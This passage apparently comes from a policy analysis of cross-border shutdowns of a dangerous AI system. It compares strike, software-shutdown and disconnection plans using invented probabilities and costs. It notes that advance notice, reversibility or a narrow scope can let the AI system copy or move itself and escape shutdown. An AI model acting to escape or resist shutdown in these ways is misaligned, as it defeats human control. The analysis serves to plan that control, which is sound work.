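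The numbers in this comparison are invented for illustration. As in the earlier example about warning the host, a misreading means that the host acts on a belief that it is under attack, and it counts as 100 units of harm. Suppose the host has a 60% chance of agreeing to the request, and the disconnection then has an 85% chance of working. The request would then stop the system 51% of the time.

The fourth plan in the table is to ask first and destroy the power supply if the host refuses. By then the host and the AI system have had time to prepare, so the attack works only half the time. But the host knows the stated reason, so the chance of a misreading after a refusal is 50% instead of 60%. Overall, this plan stops the system 71% of the time and leads to a misreading 23% of the time.

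| Plan (invented numbers) | Chance of misreading | Chance of stopping the system | Expected cost if failure costs 60 | If failure costs 200 | If failure costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the power supply | 60% | 85% | 69 | 90 | 360 |
| Unannounced software shutdown | 35% | 65% | 56 | 105 | 735 |
| Disconnection by the operator | 5% | 51% | 34 | 103 | 985 |
| Ask, then destroy the power supply if refused | 23% | 71% | 40 | 81 | 603 |

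The unannounced software shutdown is never the best plan here, because it has a considerable risk of being misread and only a mediocre chance of success. This comparison leaves out the direct harm of the outage to patients and others, which would weigh most against destroying the power supply.

### What reassures the host can also help the system

With these numbers, a request alone is best if the loss from failure would be less than 90 units. Between 90 and about 264 units, it is best to ask first and attack only after a refusal. If the AI system is dangerous enough that the loss would be greater still, the best plan is to destroy the power supply at once, which is also the plan most likely to start a war.

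Advance notice, reversibility and narrow scope reassure the host by leaving it with choices, but an unwilling host or the AI system can use those choices to defeat the shutdown. Notice gives them time to move or copy the system. If the damage is reversible, someone may reverse it too early. A narrow shutdown leaves other machines running, and the system may be on some of them.

Other features involve little or none of this conflict. The acting state can admit responsibility, sign its messages, pay for the damage, switch off its own affected systems and invite witnesses once the machines are off. None of this helps the AI system escape. As the danger rises and the acting state has to give up notice or narrow scope, it should do more of these things.

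The case for destroying the power supply also depends on its high chance of success. If the system might have copies elsewhere and the chance of success fell to 71% or less, asking first would be better no matter how dangerous the system was.

Preparation could ease the conflict further. If a peacetime agreement raised the chance of the host's consent from 60% to 90%, an immediate attack on the power supply would be the best plan only if the loss from failure exceeded about 1,440 units, compared with 264 without the agreement.
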